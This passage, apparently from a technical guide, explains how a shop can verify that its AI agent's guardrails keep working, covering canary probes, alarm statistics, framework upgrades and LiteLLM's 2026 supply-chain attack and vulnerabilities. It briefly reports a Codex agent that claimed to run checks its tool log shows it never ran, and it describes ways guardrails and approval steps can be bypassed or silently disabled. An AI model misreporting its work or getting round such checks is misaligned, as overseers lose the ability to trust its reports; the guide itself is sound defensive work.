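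The study also covers only one system, with one human operator and one operating system, and Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the Anthropic model that helped build the system and draft the paper, and they had no independent reviewer. The study omits failures that nobody had discovered by June, so the longest silent failures may have lasted more than 60 days. The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to apply to other systems, since a misnamed field or a guard that hides errors could occur in almost any software.

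The 70% figure is especially unlikely to apply to the shop. Wu's assistant wrote to a user who paid close attention to its messages. If the shop sends 200,000 replies a day and 200 of them contain another customer's data, an employee who reads 100 random replies has about a 10% chance of seeing a single violation. Reading replies is still worthwhile, since an employee may notice a kind of problem that nobody thought to test for, but the shop cannot use it as the main way to detect that claim B has failed.

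### Checks on a running system

The shop can start by testing the guardrail each time a server boots. Before accepting customers, the server sends itself a request that the guardrail must refuse, and it stays out of service unless the refusal takes effect. Toyoda and colleagues likewise required each control's refusal to take effect before they measured its coverage. For claim A, the request could be a $201 refund on a test account, which must pause for approval. As with a canary test, the server should also send a request that ought to succeed.

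Each check needs its own start-up test. Fiddler's setup instructions include sending a message with a fake key for an AI service, which the gateway should replace with a redaction label before the text reaches the model. This confirms that the secrets check works on incoming messages, but it wouldn't reveal that somebody had disabled the personal-data check or that nothing examined replies. The test also has to include checking the text the model receives, because the request succeeds whether or not the gateway redacts the key.

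A start-up test should catch an ignored setting or a misspelt model name, but it cannot catch a protection that stops working later. The shop can look for that by comparing the number of guardrail decisions with the number of actions. If the application sent 8,000 replies yesterday and the guardrail recorded 7,900 decisions, at least 100 replies went out unchecked. Equal totals don't prove that every reply was checked, though. If the guardrail checked 50 replies twice after a network error and missed 50 others, it would still record 8,000 decisions. The shop should therefore give each reply its own number and match it to its own decision.

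The record also needs to show whether each reply was allowed, blocked or not checked. Some products report "allowed" and "not checked" the same way. When Fiddler's detector times out in the fail-open setting, the service returns `NONE`, the same answer it gives for clean text. OpenAI's library has the same problem with its default value of false. With either product, every reply could have a matching decision even if the guardrail examined none of them, so the shop also has to count the errors the guardrail logs.

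Wu describes a similar confusion behind the 60-day failure, in which backups to an external disk stopped working. The operating system was denying access to both the backup program and the tools meant to diagnose the problem. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

Before version 1.88.0, LiteLLM returned HTTP 500 (server error) whenever a guardrail blocked a request. Later versions return HTTP 400 (bad request). On an older version, a dashboard that counted only 400s would miss every block, and the blocks would look like crashes.

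Scheduled probes cover much of what remains. A probe is a canary test that the shop sends through the live system at regular intervals, using a test account so that no customer or payment is involved. It would reveal an empty check or a false pass because it checks the outcome, not the guardrail's own report. With hourly probes, a guardrail that stops completely goes unnoticed for about an hour at most. At 200 violating replies a day, about eight would get through in that time, while with daily probes it could be 200.

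Probes are less reliable when only part of the system has failed. Suppose one of the shop's ten servers is running with old settings, and each probe goes to a server at random. The chance that at least one of 24 hourly probes reaches the faulty server is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Probing every server each hour would find the fault within the hour. Probes also tend to miss brief outages. If a checker is down 0.1% of the time, in short and random interruptions, an hourly probe would catch one only about once every six weeks, so the shop should rely on its error counts for those.

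Finally, the alarm has to reach someone. When the gateway in Wu's system went down, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the messages, a monitoring program logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. In another incident, a monitoring program stopped and nobody noticed for seven days. The shop should send alarms through a service that doesn't depend on its own gateway. It should also raise an alarm when a probe's success message doesn't arrive, since a probe that has stopped can't report a failure.

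### When zero blocks is a warning

The number of blocks is the easiest figure to monitor, but its value depends on volume. If violations occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number of blocks in a period follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing none while the guardrail is working is then

P(0) = e^(−λ)

where λ is the number of blocks that the shop expects in that period.

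| Expected blocks | Chance of none while the guardrail works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.25% |
| 200 | Effectively zero |

If the shop expects 200 blocks a day, a day with none should set off an alarm. The count can also reveal a partial failure. Daily counts typically vary by about 14 (the square root of 200), so a fall to 100 is far outside the normal range.

If the shop expects two blocks a day, it will see none on about 13.5% of days, or roughly 49 days a year, even when the guardrail is working. Staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off on every blank day. The shop could instead set the alarm to go off after three blank days in a row, when it would have expected six blocks. That would produce a false alarm a little less than once a year, but a guardrail that had failed would let through about six violations before anyone investigated. A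 partial failure would be even harder to detect. If the guardrail lost half its coverage, the expected number of blocks would fall from two a day to one, and blank days would become more common, but no single day would look unusual.

Real violations don't arrive as evenly as the formula assumes. One frustrated customer may trigger five blocks in ten minutes, and weekends may be quiet, so blank days are likely to be more common than the table predicts. The shop can check the prediction against its own records from a few months when its probes were passing.

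The number of blocks can also fall because the shop has moved to a model that reveals other customers' data less often. The shop can't tell from the count whether the model improved or the guardrail broke, but it can tell from a probe, which contains the same violation every time. Claim A will probably need probes too, because a small shop may receive only a couple of requests a day for refunds above $200. An hourly probe would test that claim 24 times a day.

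## Testing a new framework version before adopting it

An hourly probe can catch an update that breaks a guardrail, but by then customers are already using the new version. The shop can find most such problems earlier if it runs the new version beside the old one before it switches. A release can leave the agent working normally and still weaken a safety claim in several ways:

- The maintainers remove a check or move it to another package, and the agent runs without it.
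- A default changes. If the shop never wrote that setting down, its configuration file looks the same before and after.
- The format of messages changes, and a detector goes on reading a field that is now empty.
- A transitive package changes, although the framework's own code is the same.

Some of these cause an error immediately, for instance when the shop's code calls a function that no longer exists. That is the safer outcome, unless a developer in a hurry fixes the error by deleting the line that turned on the guardrail.

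### What a version number promises

Many projects number their releases using a convention called semantic versioning. Under Strands Agents' *Versioning and Support Policy*, the first number rises for breaking changes and removed features. The second rises for new features that work with existing code, and for warnings that a feature will be removed later. The third rises for bug fixes, security patches and documentation.

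The promise covers a project's public interface, meaning the functions, arguments and results it offers to other developers. Suppose the shop's redaction works only because the framework runs one hook before another, and the documentation doesn't mention this order. The maintainers could then swap the two hooks in a minor release without breaking their promise, and the shop's redaction would stop working.

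Version 0.9 of Eino, a framework from the CloudWeGo project, changed how two components behave without changing their interface. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino V0.9 Migration Notes*, developers who only create these components need no code changes, because the settings and constructors are the same, but the notes also list "semantic changes". In version 0.8, the components added tools to the agent's list for one model call at a time, without changing the agent's stored state. In version 0.9, they add them in a step that rewrites the state. CloudWeGo also warns that editing the tool list at the old step affects only the current model call. If a developer removed a refund tool there once, after a fraud warning, the tool could be available again on the next turn.

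Projects also adapt the version-numbering convention. The first number in the OpenAI Agents SDK's version is still 0. According to its *Release process/changelog*, breaking changes raise the second number, but changes to private interfaces and beta features raise only the third. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* for ChatKit allows breaking changes in minor versions even though ChatKit has passed 1.0. Strands Agents excludes experimental features from its compatibility guarantee. Runkle (2025), announcing LangChain 1.0, promised no breaking changes until 2.0.

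The shop therefore has to read each project's versioning rules before it chooses a version range. The range `openai-agents>=0.14.0` accepts 0.15.0, which may contain breaking changes. A range limited to 0.14.x would accept only patches, but a patch can also change a guardrail. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix to "stop streamed tool execution after known input guardrail tripwire". On version 0.14.0, a streamed run could apparently keep executing tools after an input guardrail had tripped. The shop couldn't have learned from the version number that this patch made the system safer.

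### Announced changes in three frameworks

The clearest examples come from the maintainers' own documentation. LangChain published a migration guide for version 1.0, OpenAI lists changed behaviour in its changelog, and Microsoft has a guide for moving from AutoGen to its newer Agent Framework. The maintainers announced every change in the table. The last column gives a check that could stop working if the shop missed the announcement.

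| Change | Before | After | Check at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain 1.0: approval code | A function passed as `post_model_hook` | Middleware passed to `create_agent` | Human approval |
| LangChain 1.0: the agent's stored data | Could use Pydantic models, which validate values | Only `TypedDict`, which doesn't | A rule that rejects a malformed amount |
| LangChain 1.0: name of the model step in a stream | `agent` | `model` | A check that reads only events named `agent` |
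| OpenAI 0.6.0: history at a hand-over | Separate user and assistant messages | One assistant message | A detector that reads only the customer's messages |
| OpenAI 0.8.0: a local tool server fails | The run stops | The model can receive the error and continue | Anything that relied on the stop |
| Agent Framework: tool calls | One round by default | Repeated until the agent has a final answer | A review between rounds |
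| Agent Framework: messages between agents | AutoGen's GraphFlow sends them to every agent | They follow set routes | An agent that watches the others |

The OpenAI change in 0.8.0 comes closest to turning a fail-closed system into a fail-open one. Suppose the shop's instructions require the agent to call a fraud check on a local tool server before any refund. On 0.7.0, if that server fails, the run stops without issuing the refund. On 0.8.0, the model may instead receive an error message, treat the fraud check as unavailable, and issue a $150 refund anyway. OpenAI says that `mcp_config={"failure_error_function": None}` restores the old behaviour, but that a setting on an individual server overrides the one on the agent. The shop may therefore have to change both.

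The same release moved ordinary function tools onto separate worker threads, which run in parallel within a program. OpenAI warns developers whose tools depend on data stored per thread. If the shop's web server stored the current customer's number that way, a tool on another thread would not find it. A tool that treats a missing number as "no restriction" could return any customer's orders, so there would be more violations to catch under claim B.

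In the LangChain case, a leftover `post_model_hook` argument should cause an error when the developer switches to `create_agent`. Deleting the argument lets the agent start, but if the middleware list is empty, the agent would issue the $340 refund without asking anyone. LangChain 1.0 includes ready-made approval middleware, so a careful migration can leave the shop with less of its own code to maintain. LangChain also advises developers who need to validate stored data to do so in middleware.

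AutoGen ran a single round of tool calls by default. Microsoft didn't present this as a safety feature, but an application that looked at the result of each round before starting the next could easily add a check between rounds. After the move to Microsoft's new framework, the agent may read an order, refund it and email the customer in one run. But the new framework also has protections that AutoGen lacks, including middleware that can stop a tool call and a built-in way to pause for a person's answer. Companies don't have to rush the move. VentureBeat reports that AutoGen still gets bug fixes and security patches, but no new features.

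The transition in NeMo Guardrails was safer because an old output mapping now raises an error, so the developer sees the problem before it affects a customer.

### Changes that arrive without a new package

A lock file has no effect on a model that runs on someone else's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) argues that companies should manage hosted models as dependencies, even though providers can change them without changing the address. It cites Anthropic's account of three faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests. Customers' packages and settings had not changed. It also cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Formatting alone could lower that figure, since code wrapped in extra text may not run, but an application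 that executes the output would break either way.

Chishti and colleagues propose written requirements for the model's behaviour, a separate set of tests for each kind of risk, and a gate that blocks an update when any set scores below its threshold. They tried this with 25 prompts, running each three to five times on seven Claude models. Results varied more between models on tasks that required structured data than on authentication or database tasks, which supports scoring each kind separately. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they interpret as a sign of an unannounced change.

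Randomness could also explain that failure. If a model gets a task wrong 20% of the time, it will pass five runs in a row about 33% of the time. The three researchers acknowledge this variation but don't say how many runs are enough. They also used the web interface, which doesn't show an exact model version.

A gate works for updates the shop chooses. When a provider changes a model behind the same address, the shop can only detect the change afterwards and switch to a fallback. It should request a dated model version where the provider offers one, and repeat its tests on a schedule even when no package has changed. It also needs to store the result of every case, because it may never be able to run the old model again.

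A new model can also break assumptions in an unchanged framework. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bugs that need both a particular model output and a framework that mishandles it. The researchers found the bugs by reading 3,037 actively discussed reports from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In 108 of the 255 bugs, the agent appeared to work but the result was wrong, with no error or warning.

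Of LangChain's 47 bugs, 37 were crashes and five were silent, whereas 14 of CrewAI's 36 were silent. In one LangChain case, the framework stopped because it couldn't parse a model's ordinary prose reply. In a Codex case, the agent claimed to have run a series of checks, but the tool log contained no such calls. A shop that tests a new model should therefore check the payment ledger and ignore the agent's account of what it did. Chen and colleagues counted only reports with enough discussion to analyse, and used different cut-offs for different projects, so the shares don't measure how risky each framework is.

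They also found that these bugs can depend on long conversations. In another Codex case, the framework shortened a long history and left out edits the agent had already made. If the shop's rule added up refunds from the conversation, a shortened history could omit the first $170 payment and let the second through. The tests should include long conversations, and the rule should read earlier refunds from the payment company.

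### Comparing packages and defaults

To begin the upgrade, the shop installs the new framework in a test copy of the system, produces a new lock file, and compares it line by line with the old one. Often more than one package has changed. Version 0.4.0 of OpenAI's SDK dropped support for 1.x releases of the separate `openai` package, so systems using those releases had to upgrade that package too. NewReleases' *github microsoft/agent-framework python-1.0.0* (2026) marks new minimum versions for several related packages as a breaking change. The shop's inventory shows which tests to repeat for each package that changed.

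The next step is to check the notes for every release between the old version and the new one for changed defaults, which are often outside the main package. With LangChain 1.0, the `langchain-openai` package began storing the items of a model's response in the message's `content` field, so a detector that expects plain text there may get something else. `langchain-anthropic` raised its default limit on reply length from 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) to a figure that depends on the model. Changing only the model can therefore give the detector longer replies than the shop has tested.

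Some of these defaults appear in releases that look harmless. OpenAI describes version 0.13.0 as having no breaking change, but new voice agents built on it use a newer model unless the developer names another. Version 0.7.0 lowered the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from "low" to "none". If the shop used one of those models to check messages for fraud, the checks could become less accurate after an update that appeared to concern only speed and cost.

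The shop can avoid much of this by explicitly setting every value that a safety claim needs, even when it matches the current default, so that a later change of default has no effect. It should also save the notes it relied on, since they may be removed. Microsoft's *Python 2026 Significant Changes Guide* (2026), which marks a reordering of the steps around model calls as breaking, includes a notice that Microsoft will remove the guide once the stable release is out.

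### Running both versions on the same cases

The shop then runs its canary tests on the old and new versions. It should not change the model that week, or it won't know which change caused a new failure. If the old version blocks a marker and the new one lets it through, the shop has a reason to stop the upgrade. If both versions let it through, the shop has found an existing gap.

Canary tests don't measure how well a detector recognises varied violations. For that the shop needs a collection of realistic cases, and Uber's method is a useful model. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how the company updates the written policies that its guardrail applies to customer-facing agents. Each candidate policy has to meet fixed thresholds on three collections:

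- a "golden" set of clear cases that no update may get wrong more often
- an adversarial set of attacks and difficult borderline messages
- a sample of real traffic

The team keeps the examples that prompted a change separate from the examples used to test it, and puts near-copies of a message in the same set. Otherwise a policy could pass the test by matching messages its writers had already seen.

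Pal and colleagues also caution against treating disagreement between two versions as an error rate. If the old version blocks 100 replies and the new one blocks 95 of them, the other five may be new misses or false alarms that the update fixed. At Uber, a stronger model classifies unlabelled messages without access to the guardrail's decisions. People then review the messages on which the two disagree, plus a sample on which they agree, because both can be wrong about the same message.

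The comparison should also include legitimate messages, because a test made only of violations would miss an increase in wrongly blocked messages. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden topics to a guardrail that already had a list of permitted ones, the share of violations it caught rose from 95.3% to 98.0%, but the share of legitimate messages it blocked also rose, from 3.6% to 8.2%.

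For claim B, the shop can save a set of model replies and give the same replies to both framework versions. This removes the model's randomness from the comparison. It doesn't test how a real model behaves with the new framework, so the shop still needs to run some complete conversations.

### How many cases are enough

A route that gives the same result every time needs to be tested only once. If `issue_refund` pauses a $201 refund in a test with a fake model and fixed settings, repeating that test 300 times adds nothing. The shop needs a test for every route on its coverage map, and one on each side of the $200 limit. A guardrail that runs in parallel with the agent needs a different approach, because the result can depend on which finishes first. Adding a delay to the guardrail makes the unfavourable order happen every time.

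A statistical detector needs many cases. If it misses a share *p* of violations, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, the shop sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With *n* = 300, *p* is 0.0099, so 300 trials without a miss put the miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With no misses, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Chishti and colleagues give "0% security violations" as an example of a gate threshold, but even 125 independent trials without a violation would only show that the rate is below about 2.4%.

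The shop's detector catches 95% of violations, so it won't get a perfect score, and the shop needs to know whether the new version is worse. For two separate sets of cases, the number needed per version is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The figure 0.842 gives 80% power, which means that the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five.

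| Fall in detection rate | Violating replies needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | About 76 |
| 95% to 90% | About 435 |
| 95% to 93% | About 2,200 |

These counts include only violating replies, so 435 ordinary replies with a few violations among them would not be enough. Five runs of 87 prompts would not be enough either, because runs of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. For the rise in wrongly blocked messages that Uber saw, the formula gives about 410 legitimate messages per version.

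The shop may need fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same ones and looks only at the results that differ. About 155 cases give 80% power when the new version misses everything the old one missed, plus another 5% of all cases. If six results changed, all for the worse, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. The shop still needs roughly 435 cases if the two versions make unrelated mistakes.

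### Releasing to a small share of traffic

Uber starts a new policy in shadow mode, where it evaluates a sample of real messages but its decisions have no effect. The policy then begins blocking messages in a limited release before moving to full use. The same frozen copy goes through every stage, and a person who didn't write it must approve each activation. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%. These figures come from the company and cover the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the staged process.

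A framework update needs more care than a policy update, because the framework also executes tools. If the shop ran a second, shadow copy of its refund agent on live messages, both copies could pay the customer. The shadow copy therefore needs stand-ins for every tool that has side effects. Because none of its decisions take effect, shadow mode can't test whether a detection leads to a block. The shop should repeat its canary tests in the limited release to check this.

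A small release limits the damage from a bad version but is a poor way to measure a detector. If the new version produces 1% of the shop's 200,000 daily replies, it will produce about two of the 200 violating ones. A version that blocks nothing would expose about two customers' data a day, compared with 200 in a full release. But at that rate, the shop would take about seven months to collect the 435 violating replies it needs to detect a fall in the detector's catch rate from 95% to 90%. It has to use its saved cases to check for that fall before the release.

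The limited release can quickly show a rise in errors, slow replies, or legitimate messages that the guardrail blocks, because 2,000 replies a day include plenty of these. Each conversation should stay on one version. Otherwise the old version might pause a refund and the new one resume it, a combination the shop may never have tested.

### Keeping a way back

To return to the old version, the shop needs its lock file, settings and the dated name of its model, stored together. It should also keep copies of the packages, in case a maintainer withdraws one. Uber keeps the previous policy in force when a candidate fails, and restores it if a problem appears later.

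Refunds that are waiting for a manager's approval make it harder to go back to the old version, which may not be able to read runs saved by the new one. Before the release, the shop can pause a test refund on each version and try to resume it on the other. If that fails, the shop has to settle all pending approvals before it switches in either direction.

The team should also practise rolling back to the old version once on a test server and run the canary tests afterwards, because a hurried rollback can restore the old packages but leave the new settings in place. If the new release contains a security fix, rolling back brings back the flaw it fixed.

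## Choosing between staying on a tested version and installing a fix

Pinning a version keeps a guardrail as the team tested it, but also keeps every security flaw in that version, including any that researchers find later. Installing each release as soon as it appears brings fixes early, but also brings code the team hasn't tested and, occasionally, code that an attacker wrote. Users of the LiteLLM gateway faced problems with both approaches within about six weeks in 2026.

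According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, the gateway could write API keys into its logs if a company's custom guardrail returned the whole request. LiteLLM advised users to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later. A developer who took the advice literally would have asked for `litellm>=1.82.3`, and six days later the same line could install a package that stole passwords. LiteLLM then advised affected users to pin a safe version, such as 1.82.6. That was sensible in March, but the table shows what happened to anyone who stayed there. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

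| 2026 | Event | Shop that always installs the newest version | Shop that stays on 1.82.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Attackers publish versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Gets the malware if it installs that day | Safe |
| April | LiteLLM discloses CVE-2026-35029, fixed in 1.83.0 | Has the fix | Has the flaw |
| Late April | Attackers try to use CVE-2026-42208, fixed in 1.83.7 | Has the fix | Has the flaw |
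| 2 September | The US government lists CVE-2026-59822 as exploited, fixed in 1.84.0 | Has the fix | Has the flaw |

### The malicious packages of March 2026

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, an attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which most Python developers install packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both versions contained a program that looked for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to an outside address. The attacker uploaded the packages directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who read that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

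*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code but hadn't pinned. They currently believe that a compromised copy ran during a scan and gave attackers the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. A company can therefore pin every package in its product and still be exposed through the tools it uses to build the product.

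LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, including over an hour before the first report and more than another hour before PyPI quarantined the package. PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM itself tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, and an organization investigating its own exposure should use that wider window.

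In that time, the malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had roughly 258,000 downloads, so about 46% of installations were taking whatever version was newest. Automated systems make many of these downloads, often repeatedly, so the count doesn't give the number of victims.

People were at risk if they had installed or upgraded LiteLLM without pinning its version, built a container image that did so, or used another package, such as an agent framework, that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. Users of LiteLLM's hosted service were not affected, nor were users of its official container image, in which LiteLLM pins the packages.

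Public information during the attack was unreliable. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, initially named only version 1.82.8 in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Users who responded by going back one version would still have had the malware, because 1.82.7 was also infected, which FutureSearch added to its report at 12:30 UTC. About half an hour later, FutureSearch noted that the project owner's account had closed the public discussion of the problem as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were flooding it. FutureSearch concluded that attackers had probably taken over the account.

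Akamai (2026) reports that the wider campaign used the same attack pattern in build components for two Checkmarx security scanners, and later in the package of Telnyx, a communications company. LiteLLM is the closest case to a malicious guardrail package, because companies run guardrails inside its gateway and the attackers put their code in the gateway's main program. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reports that the malware changed any guardrails, but code in that position could have done so.

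### The case for staying

A team that stays on the version it tested has evidence for its safety claims, and it would have to gather some of that evidence again if it upgraded. Any new release could also contain malicious code, as one did in March.

Many published flaws can't be exploited in a given system. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026; the same two executives, with Jaff signing as Jaffer) describe three LiteLLM flaws disclosed in April. The only one they rate critical, CVE-2026-35030, affected systems that had turned on an optional sign-in method, and turning it off removed the danger. The other two required the attacker to hold a valid key for the gateway. If the shop's own chat service holds the only key, the shop can reasonably take a few days to test the new version.

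This argument depends on the company knowing which features it uses and who can reach them. It also fails when a flaw has no workaround. For CVE-2026-35029, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, says no setting closes the flaw and advises companies to limit who gets a key.

### The case for installing the fix

Once a project announces a flaw, attackers know which versions have it and roughly where to look. CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks the gateway's keys, could let someone without a key read the gateway's database. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Sysdig, which saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it was listed in a public database. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in another *Security Update* that LiteLLM released the fix before it published the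 advisory, so anyone who was up to date was already safe.

Gateway flaws can also undo the tests that justified staying:

- **CVE-2026-35029.** LiteLLM didn't check that a person changing the gateway's live settings was an administrator. Somebody with an ordinary key might have switched off the shop's output check an hour after a canary test had passed.
- **CVE-2026-59822.** NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a check that failed open. When the gateway rejected a key, a fallback could let the request through to the agent's tools anyway. If the shop's refund tool were behind that gateway, a stranger could call it without using the agent, and the framework's approval step would never run.
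- **CVE-2026-59823.** The gateway didn't check where a user told it to send requests, so a user could make it deliver the company's model-provider keys to an outside server.

Check Point, a security company, found the last of these flaws, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. ITPro says version 1.83.9 fixes both this flaw and CVE-2026-35029, but LiteLLM and OSV list 1.83.0 as the version that fixed CVE-2026-35029. A company that installs 1.83.9 or later has both fixes on either account.

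The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-59822 (easily confused with Check Point's CVE-2026-59823) on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). viry.cz's *CVE-2026-59822* reproduces CISA's alert. The same batch includes a flaw in Starlette, a web library that many companies have only because other software they use depends on it. CISA has also listed the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42208 and, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, a third LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271.

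A listing is good evidence of attacks, but it can come late. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) dates that flaw's publication to 8 July, 56 days before CISA listed it. A company that waited for the listing would have run a version with a public flaw for those eight weeks.

### Older versions keep looser defaults

A fix may do more than repair one flaw. LangChain Core, a package that LangChain agents depend on, can save objects such as messages and prompts as text and load them later. It marks its own objects with a special key. In versions with the flaw CVE-2025-68664, a user could supply data containing the same key, and the framework would load that data as one of its own trusted objects. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) dates the advisory to 23 December 2025.

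The same patch tightened three defaults for loading saved data, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*.

| When loading saved data | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the framework may create | Any loadable class in LangChain's trusted packages | Only those on a list |
| Secrets stored in the server's environment | Available by default | Unavailable by default |
| Jinja2 templates, which can run code | Allowed | Blocked by default |

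If the shop stays on the old version because it believes nobody can reach the flaw, it also keeps all three looser defaults. It can tighten the default for secrets itself, because that setting existed before the patch. This matters for claim A because the key to the payment service may be one of those secrets, and anyone holding the key can issue refunds without going through the framework.

OSV also warns that the new defaults break some existing uses, although only the last part of the version number changed. A developer whose saved conversations no longer load may look for a workaround. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, a copy of the advisory, includes the settings that restore the old behaviour and advises using one of them only with trusted data. With those settings, the shop's lock file would show the fixed version,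 but the loader would still work in the old, looser way. Somebody should therefore review any code that a developer changes to accommodate a security fix.

### A guardrail that was itself the weakness

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails in Python and try them on a test page. LiteLLM ran the submitted code in a custom sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) reports that the code could escape the sandbox, run inside the gateway and, in LiteLLM's default image, take full control of the container. An attacker normally needed an administrator's key to do this.

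LiteLLM replaced its sandbox with an existing package, RestrictedPython. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) gives 1.83.11 as the fixed version but links to 1.83.10-stable as the patched release, so 1.83.11 is the safer choice. A company that couldn't upgrade yet could block the test page's address. Most customers wouldn't notice, because the page only tests guardrails and doesn't run them on live traffic.

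Production guardrails had a similar problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) explains that LiteLLM didn't apply the test page's safety checks when an administrator created or updated one. A security team that examined only the test page could have wrongly concluded that custom guardrails were now safe. Anderson wanted a security check small enough to analyse completely, and a guardrail that accepts arbitrary Python code is far from that.

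Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester* reports that attackers sent 569 requests to the tester page on the company's decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May, each with a guessed administrator key. GitLab's entry for the flaw is dated 11 May, and OSV's is dated 13 July. Both entries copy a notice that may have appeared elsewhere first, but a shop that watched only one database could have learned of the flaw weeks after the attempts began. The person named in the shop's inventory should also subscribe to the maintainers' own advisories.

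### Waiting periods, hashes, signatures and back-ported fixes

A waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any package version younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example. The delay gives researchers and PyPI's staff time to find and remove malware before the user installs it, but it helps only if someone notices the malware in that time. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that people found the LiteLLM malware only because a mistake in it crashed their machines. Luck clearly helped, but Trend Micro overstates the point if it means that only crashes expose malware. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI packages, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of the Telnyx package after 3 hours 42 minutes.

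A lock file gives stronger protection if it includes hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's contents. The installer rejects any download whose hash differs from the recorded one. PyPI points out that the common command `pip freeze` records versions without hashes. This matters because one version can have several files. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's July announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before this change, someone with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release, though PyPI knew of no case where this had happened. A hash check would have blocked such a file even if a version pin alone might have let it through.

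A hash doesn't show whether the original file was safe. If a developer had created a new lock file at noon on 24 March, it could have recorded the malware's hash, and every install from that lock file would then have installed the same malware.

Signatures show who released a file. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0-nightly, and users can check each signature against LiteLLM's public key. PyPI offers attestations, which show that a package came through the project's usual release process. If LiteLLM's users had been able to require attestations in March, they could have rejected the malicious packages, which skipped that process. But an attacker who controls the release process can still produce a valid attestation, and a maintainer can sign a release that contains an honest mistake. Signatures also protect the shop only if it checks them.

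Maintainers sometimes back-port a fix to an older line of releases. Users can then install it without taking all the other changes made since, so the new version differs less from the one they tested. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* lists LangChain Core fixes in both 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, so a company still on 0.3 didn't have to move to 1.x to get the fix. Similarly, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* lists fixes for a later LiteLLM flaw in 1.88.6 and 1.96.2. A company should find out which lines the maintainers still repair before pinning one, because a volunteer project may repair only the newest.

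### A seven-day wait in two emergencies

If the shop had set its installer to ignore releases less than seven days old, the installer would have ignored LiteLLM 1.82.7 until the morning of 31 March. PyPI quarantined that version shortly after 13:00 UTC on 24 March, more than six days earlier, so the shop would have avoided it. A one-day wait would also have been enough for both LiteLLM and Telnyx. The other six days protect against malware that takes longer to find.

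Now suppose that maintainers publish a fix and an advisory on the same day, and that attacks begin on day three. Under the same setting, the shop installs the fix on day seven, after four days in which attackers were using the flaw. In general, the shop's exposure in days is

*E* = *w* − *g* − *a*

where *w* is the waiting period, *g* is how long before the advisory the maintainers released the fix, and *a* is the time from the advisory to the first attacks. If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. With the 36 hours that Sysdig observed (*a* = 1.5) and no head start, a seven-day wait leaves the shop exposed for 5.5 days. If the maintainers had released the fix five days before the advisory, that would fall to half a day.

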